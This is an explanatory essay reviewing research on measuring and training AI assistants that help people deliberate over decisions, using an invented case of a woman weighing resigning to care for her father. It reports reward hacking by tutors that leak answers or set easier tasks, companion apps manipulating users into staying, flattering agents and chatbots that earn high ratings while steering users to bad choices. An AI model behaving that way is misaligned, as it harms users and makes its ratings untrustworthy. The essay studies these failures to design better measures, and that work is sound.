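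They also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant said the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Encouragingly, this means people can like an assistant that questions them. But everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether either assistant would have stopped too soon. A finished document is also easier to judge than a decision about a parent.

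On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the untrained model. But the training also made it worse at answering unambiguous questions directly, which it did 72.3% of the time, down from 90.4%.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid details from full descriptions of pictures and rewarded an assistant for the share of those details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. A pleasant question therefore earned no reward unless it recovered a detail. They then asked 76 people to recreate pictures with the help of either the trained assistant or the original model, and let them stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, finished in 440 seconds instead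 of 534, and got images closer to the target. Its questions were about 21 words longer, so effort may have fallen less than the number of questions did.

In simulations where the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing detail than when they had to ask one question per detail. During training they had not controlled the number of questions, so they had not learned when to stop.

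An assistant can end deliberation too soon without being trained on approval. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models, including GPT-5, problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge that lacked essential facts. The models usually recognized that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often answered before they had enough information, although no users were rating their own satisfaction or certainty. A company that finds its assistant ending deliberation early should therefore compare it with the version that preceded training on ratings, because the problem may already have been there.

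### When fewer questions are better

Rewarding an assistant for the number of questions it asks would be a mistake. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more, follow-up questions rose to 42% of its messages, well above the human rate, but their timing matched that of people's questions only slightly better than before. Wu and colleagues also tested the untrained model with instructions to ask questions. It asked unnecessary ones, and one participant complained of getting the same questions "over and over". In counselling dialogues, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added penalties during training for asking two or more questions at once and for ending with a stock phrase such as "Anything else I can support you with?".

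Some questions mainly keep the user talking. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes a man who told his companion that he felt a bit down. After talking about it, he said he felt better. The conversation could naturally have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers sent 1,200 goodbye messages to companion apps. The manipulative responses they identified included questions that pressed the user to answer and replies that ignored the goodbye. A company that rewarded its assistant for time spent or messages sent would encourage this behavior, and the assistant would seem thorough to anyone who judged it by the number of questions it asked.

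Other users need help to stop because they ruminate, going over the same worry without getting any further. If Ruth asks for the sixth time whether a good daughter would hesitate, another open-ended question about her feelings may only lead her to go over it again. An assistant that pointed out that she had already answered this question, and suggested she sleep on it, might get a higher clarity rating from her and deserve it.

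### Telling justified closure from early closure

The formula that Pranav M R and colleagues use for the value of a question provides a basis for a test. In words, it is

value of asking = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

Suppose we score Ruth's options from 0 to 100 by how well they serve what matters to her. Resigning scores 60 and taking unpaid leave scores 80, but she doesn't know whether her employer grants leave, and the chance that it does is 30%. If she doesn't ask, her best choice is to resign, which scores 60. If she asks, she has a 30% chance of 80 and a 70% chance of 60, which averages 66. Asking therefore gains her 6 points on average, so she should ask unless the time and worry of finding out would outweigh that gain. Asking is worthwhile even if the answer turns out to be no. A question about removal vans is worth nothing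 at this stage if no answer would change her choice.

Ruth stops deliberating too early if she hasn't examined a question that is worth the effort of pursuing and has a realistic answer that would change her choice. Otherwise, she is justified in stopping, even if she still feels torn. This test doesn't depend on how certain she is. She could be 70% or 95% sure and still have a valuable question left to ask, or be 55% sure with nothing useful left to find out. The same test separates reflection from rumination. Asking again whether she is a good daughter probably has no value, but it might be worth asking whether her promise to her mother would still bind her if her father didn't want her there.

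Nobody can supply exact numbers for a real decision, and Ruth's scores may change as she thinks, but a developer could still apply the rule roughly to a sample of finished conversations. Reviewers would read each transcript and list the most important questions left unexamined. They would then ask the user whether possible answers would change her decision, for example "If you could take six months' unpaid leave, would you still resign?" If she would not, and such leave is plausible and easy to check, the assistant ended her deliberation too early. If she left knowing that the question was open and planning to phone her employer, her deliberation continued after the conversation. She is free to stop whenever she likes, so the test should count against the assistant only if it encouraged her to stop or never mentioned the question.

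The assistant shouldn't do the reviewing alone, since the models that Huang and colleagues tested underestimated how much information they were missing. Their study offers a useful precedent in a measure called final sufficiency, which records whether a model had gathered enough information to determine the answer, whether or not it then answered correctly. They could score this exactly because each structured problem had a known set of missing facts. Ruth's decision has no such list, and a diligent reviewer can always think of one more question, so the developer would need to decide in advance how likely and how important a change must be to count.

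People may also mispredict what they would do if they learned something new. To check, a company could randomly select some conversations that the assistant is about to end and ask those users the reviewers' most important question. It could then compare how many of them change their plans with how many do when conversations end as usual. If the question leads few users to change their plans, the assistant is mostly stopping at a reasonable point, but if it leads many to, the assistant is stopping too early, even if its clarity ratings are high.

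## Checking what the user has understood

A clarity rating can miss whatever the assistant left out. A knowledge check would catch such omissions, because it tests Ruth's understanding of the decision against an answer key or a rubric. The company could test users before and after the conversation and reward the assistant for the improvement, so that it would get no reward for reassurance alone.

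The questions should cover which options exist, how likely the important outcomes are, and what each option would lead to. In this invented example, Ruth takes a five-question test before the conversation and again afterwards. The last two columns show how she might do if the assistant mostly reassured her and if it examined her options with her.

| Question | Correct answer | Before | After reassurance | After examination |
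|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you take time off to care for your father without resigning? | Yes, up to six months, unpaid | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| What happens to your pension if you resign now? | You keep what you have earned but earn no more | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| How likely is your father to need daily help within two years? | About one in five, according to his specialist | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
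| If you resign, can you have your post back later? | Only by applying for a vacancy | Right | Right | Right |
| Can your father get paid help at home? | Possibly, once the council has assessed him | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| **Score** | | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Clarity rating** | | 3 | 5 | 3 |

After the reassuring conversation, Ruth feels completely clear and still gets four of the five questions wrong. To turn such scores into a reward, a developer could divide the gain by the room for improvement, as Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) do when training AI tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma*:

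reward = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The reassuring conversation earns 0 and the other earns (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The division gives the assistant a reason to help users who already know a lot, but it also magnifies the effect of luck. If a user goes from four right answers out of five to all five by guessing, the assistant earns the maximum reward of 1, so a developer would have to average over many users.

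Marking answers right or wrong also doesn't measure how sure Ruth is of each one. The company could instead ask for a probability and penalize its squared distance from the truth, as the Brier score does for weather forecasts. If Ruth can get leave but puts the chance at 5%, the penalty is 0.95², or 0.90. If the assistant makes her doubt this and she says 50%, the penalty falls to 0.25. The assistant would then be rewarded for raising justified doubt, which would probably lower its reward under clarity ratings.

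Users can learn from the first test itself. Ruth, for example, learns from a question about leave that leave might exist. To avoid this, the company could randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant, test them only afterwards, and compare the scores.

### Feeling that one has learned

Asking Ruth how much she had learned would be quicker, but people can give the worse lesson the higher rating. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes with the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more than the lecture students but felt they had learned less.

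The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* adds that some students found the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors. Deslauriers explains that a superb lecture feels like learning even if students won't remember it an hour later. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning.

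*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey with a similar pattern. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the gap didn't appear in a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, where students felt they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. Ruth is closer to the physics beginners on pensions and Parkinson's disease.

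None of these students rated how clear they felt about a decision, but an assistant that gives Ruth a fluent explanation is like the lecture, and one that makes her work through her options is like the active class.

### Choosing the questions

Decision-aid researchers have chosen what a test should cover in several ways. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening* used ten questions on the areas identified as important in professional guidelines on consent. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* drew on an earlier study of what citizens wanted to know. The 14 questions in *Improving treatment decision-making in bipolar II disorder* tested both the gist and exact numbers. The gist would often be enough for Ruth. She needs to know that her father probably won't need daily help soon, but she doesn't have to remember the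 figure.

People also differ in what they want to know. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) cites a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to hear how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. A sensible test would start with the questions people facing the decision ask, then add facts they wouldn't think to ask about, such as the leave policy.

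Language models could draft the questions about each user's own employer and pension. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) had GPT-4o write exercises for a Python course from the course materials, checked them automatically, and had teaching assistants review them. A company could do something similar with a leave policy and a pension statement, as long as the assistant being trained didn't write its own test.

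Under a widely used rule from Marteau and colleagues (2001), a choice is informed if the person both knows enough and acts in line with their attitude. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* applies this rule to breast screening. A woman with adequate knowledge makes an informed choice if she favors screening and attends, or if she is against it and stays away. By this rule, Ruth's choice after the reassuring conversation is uninformed, however well it fits her wish to move in. After the other conversation, she could make an informed choice to resign or to take leave.

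The result depends on what score researchers count as adequate knowledge. The sickle cell study required more than half the answers to be right, and acknowledged that there is no absolute standard. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* required four out of six. If Ruth got three of her five questions right, she would meet the first standard but not the second. A reward with a cut-off would also give the assistant no credit for taking a user from no right answers to two, so the gain in right answers is a better training signal. The anomaly-scan study also required deliberation, because someone can know the facts and act on an attitude without having weighed the two together.

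### Explaining it in her own words

Someone can pick the right answer from a list without understanding it. Clinicians often use teach-back, asking patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. The assistant could ask Ruth how she would explain to her brother what resigning would do to her job and her pension. A rubric might give one point each for saying that she would lose the right to her post, that her pension would stop building up, and that taking leave would let her keep her right to the post.

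A harder task is to state the best case for the option she has rejected. Suppose she has decided to resign, and the assistant asks why a sensible person in her position might take six months' leave instead. The rubric could give a point for each of these:

- The facts about leave are right.
- The reason is one that a supporter of leave would actually give.
- The answer connects leave to something Ruth cares about.
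- She can say what would have to be true for leave to be the better choice.

The answer "It would suit someone less devoted to their father" gets no points, while "I'd find out whether we can live together, and if we can't, I'd still have my job and wouldn't be so afraid of being poor at 75" gets all four. She can score well without changing her mind, and the grader, whether a person or a model, shouldn't give her extra credit for changing it.

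This task is less established than teach-back. With both, the assistant could supply a polished answer for the user to repeat. People who train AI tutors have faced the same problem.

### Tutors trained on students' results

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small Llama model to give mathematics students replies that were likely to lead to a correct answer. They collected several possible replies for each point in a conversation. One model predicted whether the student would answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o graded the reply's teaching quality. They trained the tutor to prefer replies that scored well on both. The predicted chance of a correct next answer was 0.65 with this tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. Its teaching grade was almost the same as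 GPT-4o's.

The trained tutor achieved this mainly by setting easier tasks. In one problem, GPT-4o asked the student to recalculate a total profit, while the trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2. Smaller steps can be good teaching, but a reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish better understanding from easier questions. An assistant that could choose Ruth's test questions could also increase its reward by choosing easier ones.

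In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) chose a mathematics problem in advance. A language model playing the student tried it before and after a conversation with the tutor. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty if judge models found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

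| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, penalty 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor produced the largest measured gain in the table but taught the least, because the student could copy the answer from the conversation.

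Macina and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, tried to remove the tutor's incentive to give answers away. They tested the simulated student on a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. They also hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could use only what it had written. They applied a fixed penalty to any conversation in which the tutor said something false or revealed the solution.

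The new test was not enough on its own. A small tutor trained without the fixed penalty handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method. The student's normalized gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving away answers no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not remove the habit. Each version was trained only once. The full method also had a welcome side effect in the largest tutor, where requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, although the reward did not include them.

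A reflection assistant needs a different rule about what to tell the user. A mathematics student should work out the answer, but Ruth has no reason to work out her employer's leave policy herself, so the assistant should tell her what it is. But it should leave the decision to her, which means the penalty should apply to false statements and to telling her what to choose.

### Simulated students and real ones

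All three experiments used simulated students, who may reveal little about a tutor's quality. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, tutors that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced about half the gain of the better ones. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the dependence on believable simulated students the most overlooked problem.

One response is to build simulators from real people's records. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trained models to imitate individual chess players. The models predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it imitated the player. The researchers then used one simulator to train a chess tutor. Experts rated this tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, but the study didn't test whether people learned more from it.

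Chung and colleagues did measure learning in real students, 770 of them in ten Taipei high schools over five months. All the students had the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm used their attempts and chats to estimate what they knew and chose the difficulty of the next exercise, while the others got a fixed sequence. The students with tailored exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI help, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. This shows that software can use signs of understanding to improve real learning. But the algorithm chose the exercises, not the chatbot's replies, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a company trained replies on test results.

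People must be tested without the assistant's help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a randomized trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without the tutor. Ruth should answer with the chat window closed, because she won't have the assistant when she talks to her manager.

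### Raising the score without helping

An assistant that learns what the test covers may teach little else. The company can keep the questions hidden, draw them from a large pool, and change the details, such as by asking which of Ruth's plans would still work if leave lasted only three months. But these measures can't protect advice that helps only after the test. Macina and colleagues' largest tutor stopped asking students to work independently, which the researchers attribute to a reward that covered only a single problem. Ruth's assistant might likewise stop suggesting that she phone her employer or ask her father what he wants. The company could partly address this by giving Ruth credit for recognizing what she doesn't know. The anomaly-scan study counted "I do not know" as wrong, but "I don't know whether he wants me there, and I'll ask him on Sunday" is the best answer Ruth could give.

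True statements can also steer her. An assistant could teach her all five answers and then spend ten minutes on how lonely her father is. Research on breast-screening tools shows that well-informed people can still lean toward different choices. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making* (Villain, Downham and colleagues, 2025) found that online tools improved knowledge overall. Tools that didn't adapt to the individual raised the rate of informed choices by 60%, though results varied widely between trials, and raised the share of women who intended to skip screening by 88%. Personalized tools raised long-term attendance by 14%, but many of them were for women who had missed screening, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which facts were presented. Still, the review describes the non-personalized tools as potentially harmful to screening programs,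 which shows how easily a sponsor can come to prefer one answer.

The best defense is to write questions on the strongest points for and against each option, preferably with help from people who chose differently. The best-case task also helps, because someone who has heard only one side will struggle with it. The company could also give a random group of users a balanced leaflet with the same facts. If the assistant's users score the same as the leaflet's readers but resign far more often, something other than the tested facts is influencing their decisions.

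Tests also take a lot of time and effort from users. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for a graduate admissions exam. The 2,383 participants took 27-question tests lasting 41 or 47 minutes before and after an hour of tutoring. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than no tutoring, equivalent to about a third of a question on a five-question test. Ruth would not sit through such an exam at eleven at night, after talking about her father's illness, and a test short enough for her to accept would provide little information about her conversation alone.

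A company with many users doesn't need to give each one a full test. By asking 1,000 randomly chosen users of each version one question, it can estimate the share who answer correctly to within about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large difference between versions if most of the invited users reply. Training needs far more data, because a reward model would have to learn which conversations lead to right answers. Teach-back is less of a burden, since Ruth may have to explain the decision to her brother anyway.

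The company has no list of correct answers to questions about values. It could instead reward agreement between Ruth's attitude and her choice, but an assistant can produce agreement by changing either one. If it talks her into wanting to resign and she resigns, the two match. Asking her before the conversation what matters to her makes this harder, but scoring her against those answers would penalize an assistant that helped her see, for good reasons, that her promise to her mother never required her to give up her job. It is safer to leave her values out of the score and test only whether she understands what each option would mean for them. She can know exactly what she would lose by resigning and still decide that keeping the promise matters more.

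## Measuring again after the user has acted

Ruth may answer every question on the knowledge test correctly, resign, and discover after a month in her father's spare room that the arrangement suits neither of them. No answer she could have given on the evening of the conversation would have shown this. The company could find out with a delayed measure, such as asking her again three months later whether she stands by her decision.

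Waiting helps because the rating she gives that evening is partly a forecast. When she presses 4, she is predicting that she can live on less, will find work again, and will get along with her father. The assistant can make that forecast more optimistic without changing what will happen to her.

### Rewarding outcomes instead of forecasts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference in two formulas. Let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends and s a possible state of the world. EU(s, z) is how well she can expect things to go if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in that state of mind would. Slightly simplified, and adding up over all possible states:

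Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

In the foresight value, b(s | z) is the probability the user gives to each state after the conversation. In the hindsight value, P(s) comes from a world model, which predicts what the world is like without access to the conversation. Both values reflect the conversation's effect on what she does, but only the foresight value also reflects its effect on how well she expects things to turn out.

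Suppose taking unpaid leave would be worth 65 to Ruth, while resigning would be worth 80 if she could later find another permanent job and 40 if she couldn't. The real chance of finding one is 30%. One assistant tells her that experienced people always find work, so she puts the chance at 90% and resigns. Another tells her the real chance, and she takes leave.

| Assistant (invented values) | Ruth's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
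|---|---|---|---|
| Gives rosy odds | Resign | 76 | 52 |
| Gives real odds | Take leave | 65 | 65 |

A reward based on foresight favors the rosy assistant by 11 points, while one based on hindsight favors the honest assistant by 13.

Real outcomes take time to arrive, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect training data is hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. After each conversation, the user makes a choice, the world model generates a likely result, and only then an evaluator gives feedback. The world model may be wrong about the job market, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told Ruth, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating her prospects. However, the evaluator still sees the conversation, so the assistant could get better feedback by being charming.

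### An experiment with shoppers

The researchers tested this on chatbots that advise people on what to buy. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three options or nothing. Only the chatbot can see each option's features and price, so the customer has to ask about them. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

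During training, a large language model played the customer and chose the more satisfactory of two shops' chatbots. In standard training it made this choice right after picking a product, and in hindsight training it was first told whether its purchase had the required feature. With one small Llama model, standard training led to a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model itself served as the world model, so the simulation didn't have to be very accurate.

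The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of another Llama model. People rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
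| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these chatbots by their immediate ratings would see no real difference, or would release the worse one. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant correlation for the chatbot with standard training. A customer's rating of the standard chatbot was therefore a poor guide to whether the purchase was any good.

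These people rated their satisfaction with a service, not their clarity, and the whole study took them about five minutes. The delay could be so short because the experimenters had told each shopper which features the product must have, and anyone could check whether it had them. Nobody can check like that whether Ruth was right to put her promise before her pension. A simulation could produce a plausible course for her father's illness, but someone would still have to judge how she would feel about living through it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people value the same outcome differently, and that decisions with many stages may need more elaborate simulation.

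Ruth's decision also has consequences for decades. Liang and colleagues prove that an evaluation ending N steps after the conversation can misjudge the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

times the range of possible rewards in one step, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a year and each year counts for 97% of the previous one, an evaluation with N = 1 can still miss 94% of everything at stake (0.97²). It would take an N of 22 to bring this below half. A television reveals most of its faults in the first week, but Ruth will not know what resigning did to her old age until she is old.

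### Options the user never hears about

Hindsight can also fail to reveal a better option that the user didn't choose. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and its racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't show that the cheaper one would also have worked.

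If Ruth never hears about unpaid leave, she may resign, manage tolerably well, and give the conversation a good rating a year later. The researchers' fuller version of hindsight, in which the evaluator learns about every option, would expose the omission. A company could imitate it by telling users at the follow-up which important options the conversation left out and asking whether they would have chosen differently. This would be cruel to Ruth if she had resigned months earlier and couldn't return. It would be kinder and more useful to contact her before her notice period ends, when she can still change her mind.

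### Harms that users notice and harms they don't

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study led by Anthropic researchers, shows what ratings look like when real conversations go wrong. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to the assistant, or let it script a personal action. False belief was the most common risk, and severe cases of it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

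The researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the transcript showed signs that harm had actually happened, thumbs-up rates were far below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, but still above average if they had come to believe something false.

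In the larger sample, some people sent messages written by Claude to partners, relatives or former partners, then came back and said "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in conspiracies or in a love interest's hidden feelings. Some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still expressed the belief and no regret. Each pattern is based on roughly 50 conversations.

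Part of the split comes from the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret something tend to press thumbs-down. They also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a better conversation. Even so, the contrast suggests that a delayed measure will work when later events show users their mistake, as when someone sends a message and soon gets an angry reply, or rereads it and winces. But a person who believes that their colleagues are spying on them can fit almost anything that happens into the belief. Similarly, if the assistant persuades Ruth that her brother has never cared about their father, she may stop phoning her brother. His silence will then seem to prove it, so she would report no regret if asked three months later.

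The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between responses, would favor risky replies as users' thumbs-up ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 responses to each, and selected the responses that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This preference model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, so the result doesn't show that a reward model trained only on users' ratings would avoid increasing that share. It does show that a more carefully built model can avoid making the problem worse while doing little to reduce it. The grader that labelled the responses was noisy, and the true effects may be even smaller.

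### What a regret score contains

Medical researchers have measured regret for decades, usually with the Decision Regret Scale. According to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, the scale dates from 2003 and is the most widely used instrument of its kind. Patients rate how far they agree with five statements, such as that they made the right decision or would make the same choice again, and researchers convert the answers to a percentage.

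*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* explains that people may feel regret because they blame themselves for deciding badly or because they learn that another choice would have turned out better. Only the self-blame is about deliberation. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who had made decisions for relatives in intensive care, notes that the regret scale focuses more on the option and its outcome than on the decision process. So Ruth could decide well and still score high on regret, just because her father died soon after she moved in.

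A company comparing two versions of its assistant can partly deal with luck by assigning users to them at random and averaging each group's scores, since about as many fathers are likely to die early in one group as in the other. Random assignment also balances users' personality, income and health, which *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* suggests may strongly affect the scores.

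Averaging still leaves the question of when to ask. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* describes a large study of men with prostate cancer in which regret became more common over time among those who had radiotherapy and less common among those whose doctors only monitored the disease. Early and late surveys could therefore make different treatments look better. Ruth's answer might reflect her relief at no longer driving two hours each way if she is asked after three months, and her smaller pension if she is asked after ten years. An assistant trained on the early survey would learn to favor choices that feel good soon after they are made.

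People also tend to rate a choice more favorably once they have made it, particularly if they can't undo it. This would not bias a comparison between versions of the assistant if it raised everyone's later ratings equally, but a version that steers people into irreversible choices gives them more to justify. If Ruth quits her job instead of taking unpaid leave, she can't simply return to work after admitting that moving in was a mistake, so she has a strong reason to believe that she did the right thing. She could therefore report less regret after quitting, even if it was the worse decision.

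Still, regret does seem to reflect, in part, how people decided. *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* asked men, when they chose a treatment, whether they had taken as much time as they needed, and followed them afterwards. Those who had felt rushed were more likely to report regret. An anxious man might report both feeling rushed and regret, so the link needn't be causal, but it is what one would expect if ending deliberation early does harm that appears later.

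A company could measure Ruth's decision process more closely by asking whether she has since learned anything that she could have found out beforehand and that would have changed her choice, rather than whether she regrets resigning. That would include the leave policy but not her father's sudden death.

### Following up real advice

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) describes the trial that comes closest to testing a reflection assistant with a follow-up. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting career goals. One group talked to "Leon", a career coach built on Claude, about their background, what energized them and what mattered most to them. The second group answered written questions on the same topics, and the third only typed in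 their goals.

Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with written questions and 3.02 with no support. The coach's advantage over no support was a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33, p = 0.016). Its advantage over written reflection was not statistically significant (d = 0.08, p = 0.54).

Straight after the session, people were more willing to recommend the coach than the written questions (d = 0.52). After two weeks that difference was no longer significant, although the coach still scored higher than no support. A builder who relied on the first survey would conclude that the conversation had added a lot to a cheap questionnaire, which the second survey does little to support.

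Progress is a doubtful measure of deliberation, though. The coach made people feel more accountable for their goals than the written questions did, but no more likely to pursue goals for reasons of their own. The researchers' analysis suggests that feeling accountable helped people make progress. If Leon had helped Ruth set the goal of resigning by June, she might have acted on it because she felt obliged to, and the follow-up would have recorded that as progress.

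The fact that someone followed advice doesn't show that the advice was good either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, and they were no less likely to do so when the stakes were high. Yet their well-being was no better than the control group's.

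In the same trial, people who had received personal advice felt worse than the control group right after the conversation, but this difference had gone by the follow-up. Immediate ratings can therefore understate a conversation's value as well as overstate it. Talking about a sick father is less cheerful than talking about gardening, so an assistant trained on users' mood right after the conversation would learn to steer them away from painful subjects.

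A clarity rating repeated after a month would be hard to interpret, as Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. They analyzed a randomized trial in which students and other adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a journal. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who had used the agent were slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful afterward than those who wrote alone. They were also more flexible about their careers and, a month later, were exploring more widely. Whether their lower commitment is a failure depends on whether their earlier plans were worth committing to.

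In the transcripts, the agent praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them, but Nepal and colleagues found no link between praise and any outcome. The agent also asked again when people hesitated, whereas the journal posed each decision once, and the people the agent pressed most reported the most doubt at the end. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but people who were already unsure would also have hesitated more and so been pressed more. If the pressure did cause it, a delayed clarity rating would rightly count against an assistant that hurried Ruth, but it would also count against one that left her with a well-founded doubt about her plan.

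### Missing replies and faint signals

Delayed measures depend on participants responding to the follow-up. Schimpf and colleagues could analyze only 323 of their 517 participants, or 62.5%. Of the 84 who abandoned the first session, 53 were in the written-reflection group, which had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questions. Those who stayed in that group may have been unusually patient, which could have made written reflection look better than it was. Dropout between the two sessions was similar in all three groups.

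Unequal response rates can reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose 20% of version A's users regret their decision and 30% of version B's do. Among A's users, 60% reply to the survey whether or not they have regrets, so the measured regret rate is correct at 20%. B's contented users also reply at 60%, but those with regrets are angry with the company, and only 30% of them reply. For every 1,000 people who used B, the survey receives 420 replies from contented users and 90 from those with regrets. B's measured regret rate is therefore 17.6%, which makes it look better than A.

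Paying people helps get follow-up responses. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, who came from a paid research panel. A company could pay a small random sample of users to reply instead of sending everyone an email that most will ignore. Counting return visits, as Meta's researchers did to support their use of hearts, is easier but doesn't measure how the decision went.

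Even with perfect replies, one conversation is a small part of what happens to someone in three months. Ruth will also talk to her brother, her manager and her father's doctor. Suppose regret scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a better version of the assistant lowers the average by 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a company would need about 1,600 replies for each version, or about 2,560 users if it lost the same share as Schimpf and colleagues did. That is feasible for a company choosing between two versions. But to train the assistant, the company needs to know which conversations were good, and a single regret score is almost no evidence of that when the standard deviation is ten times the effect.

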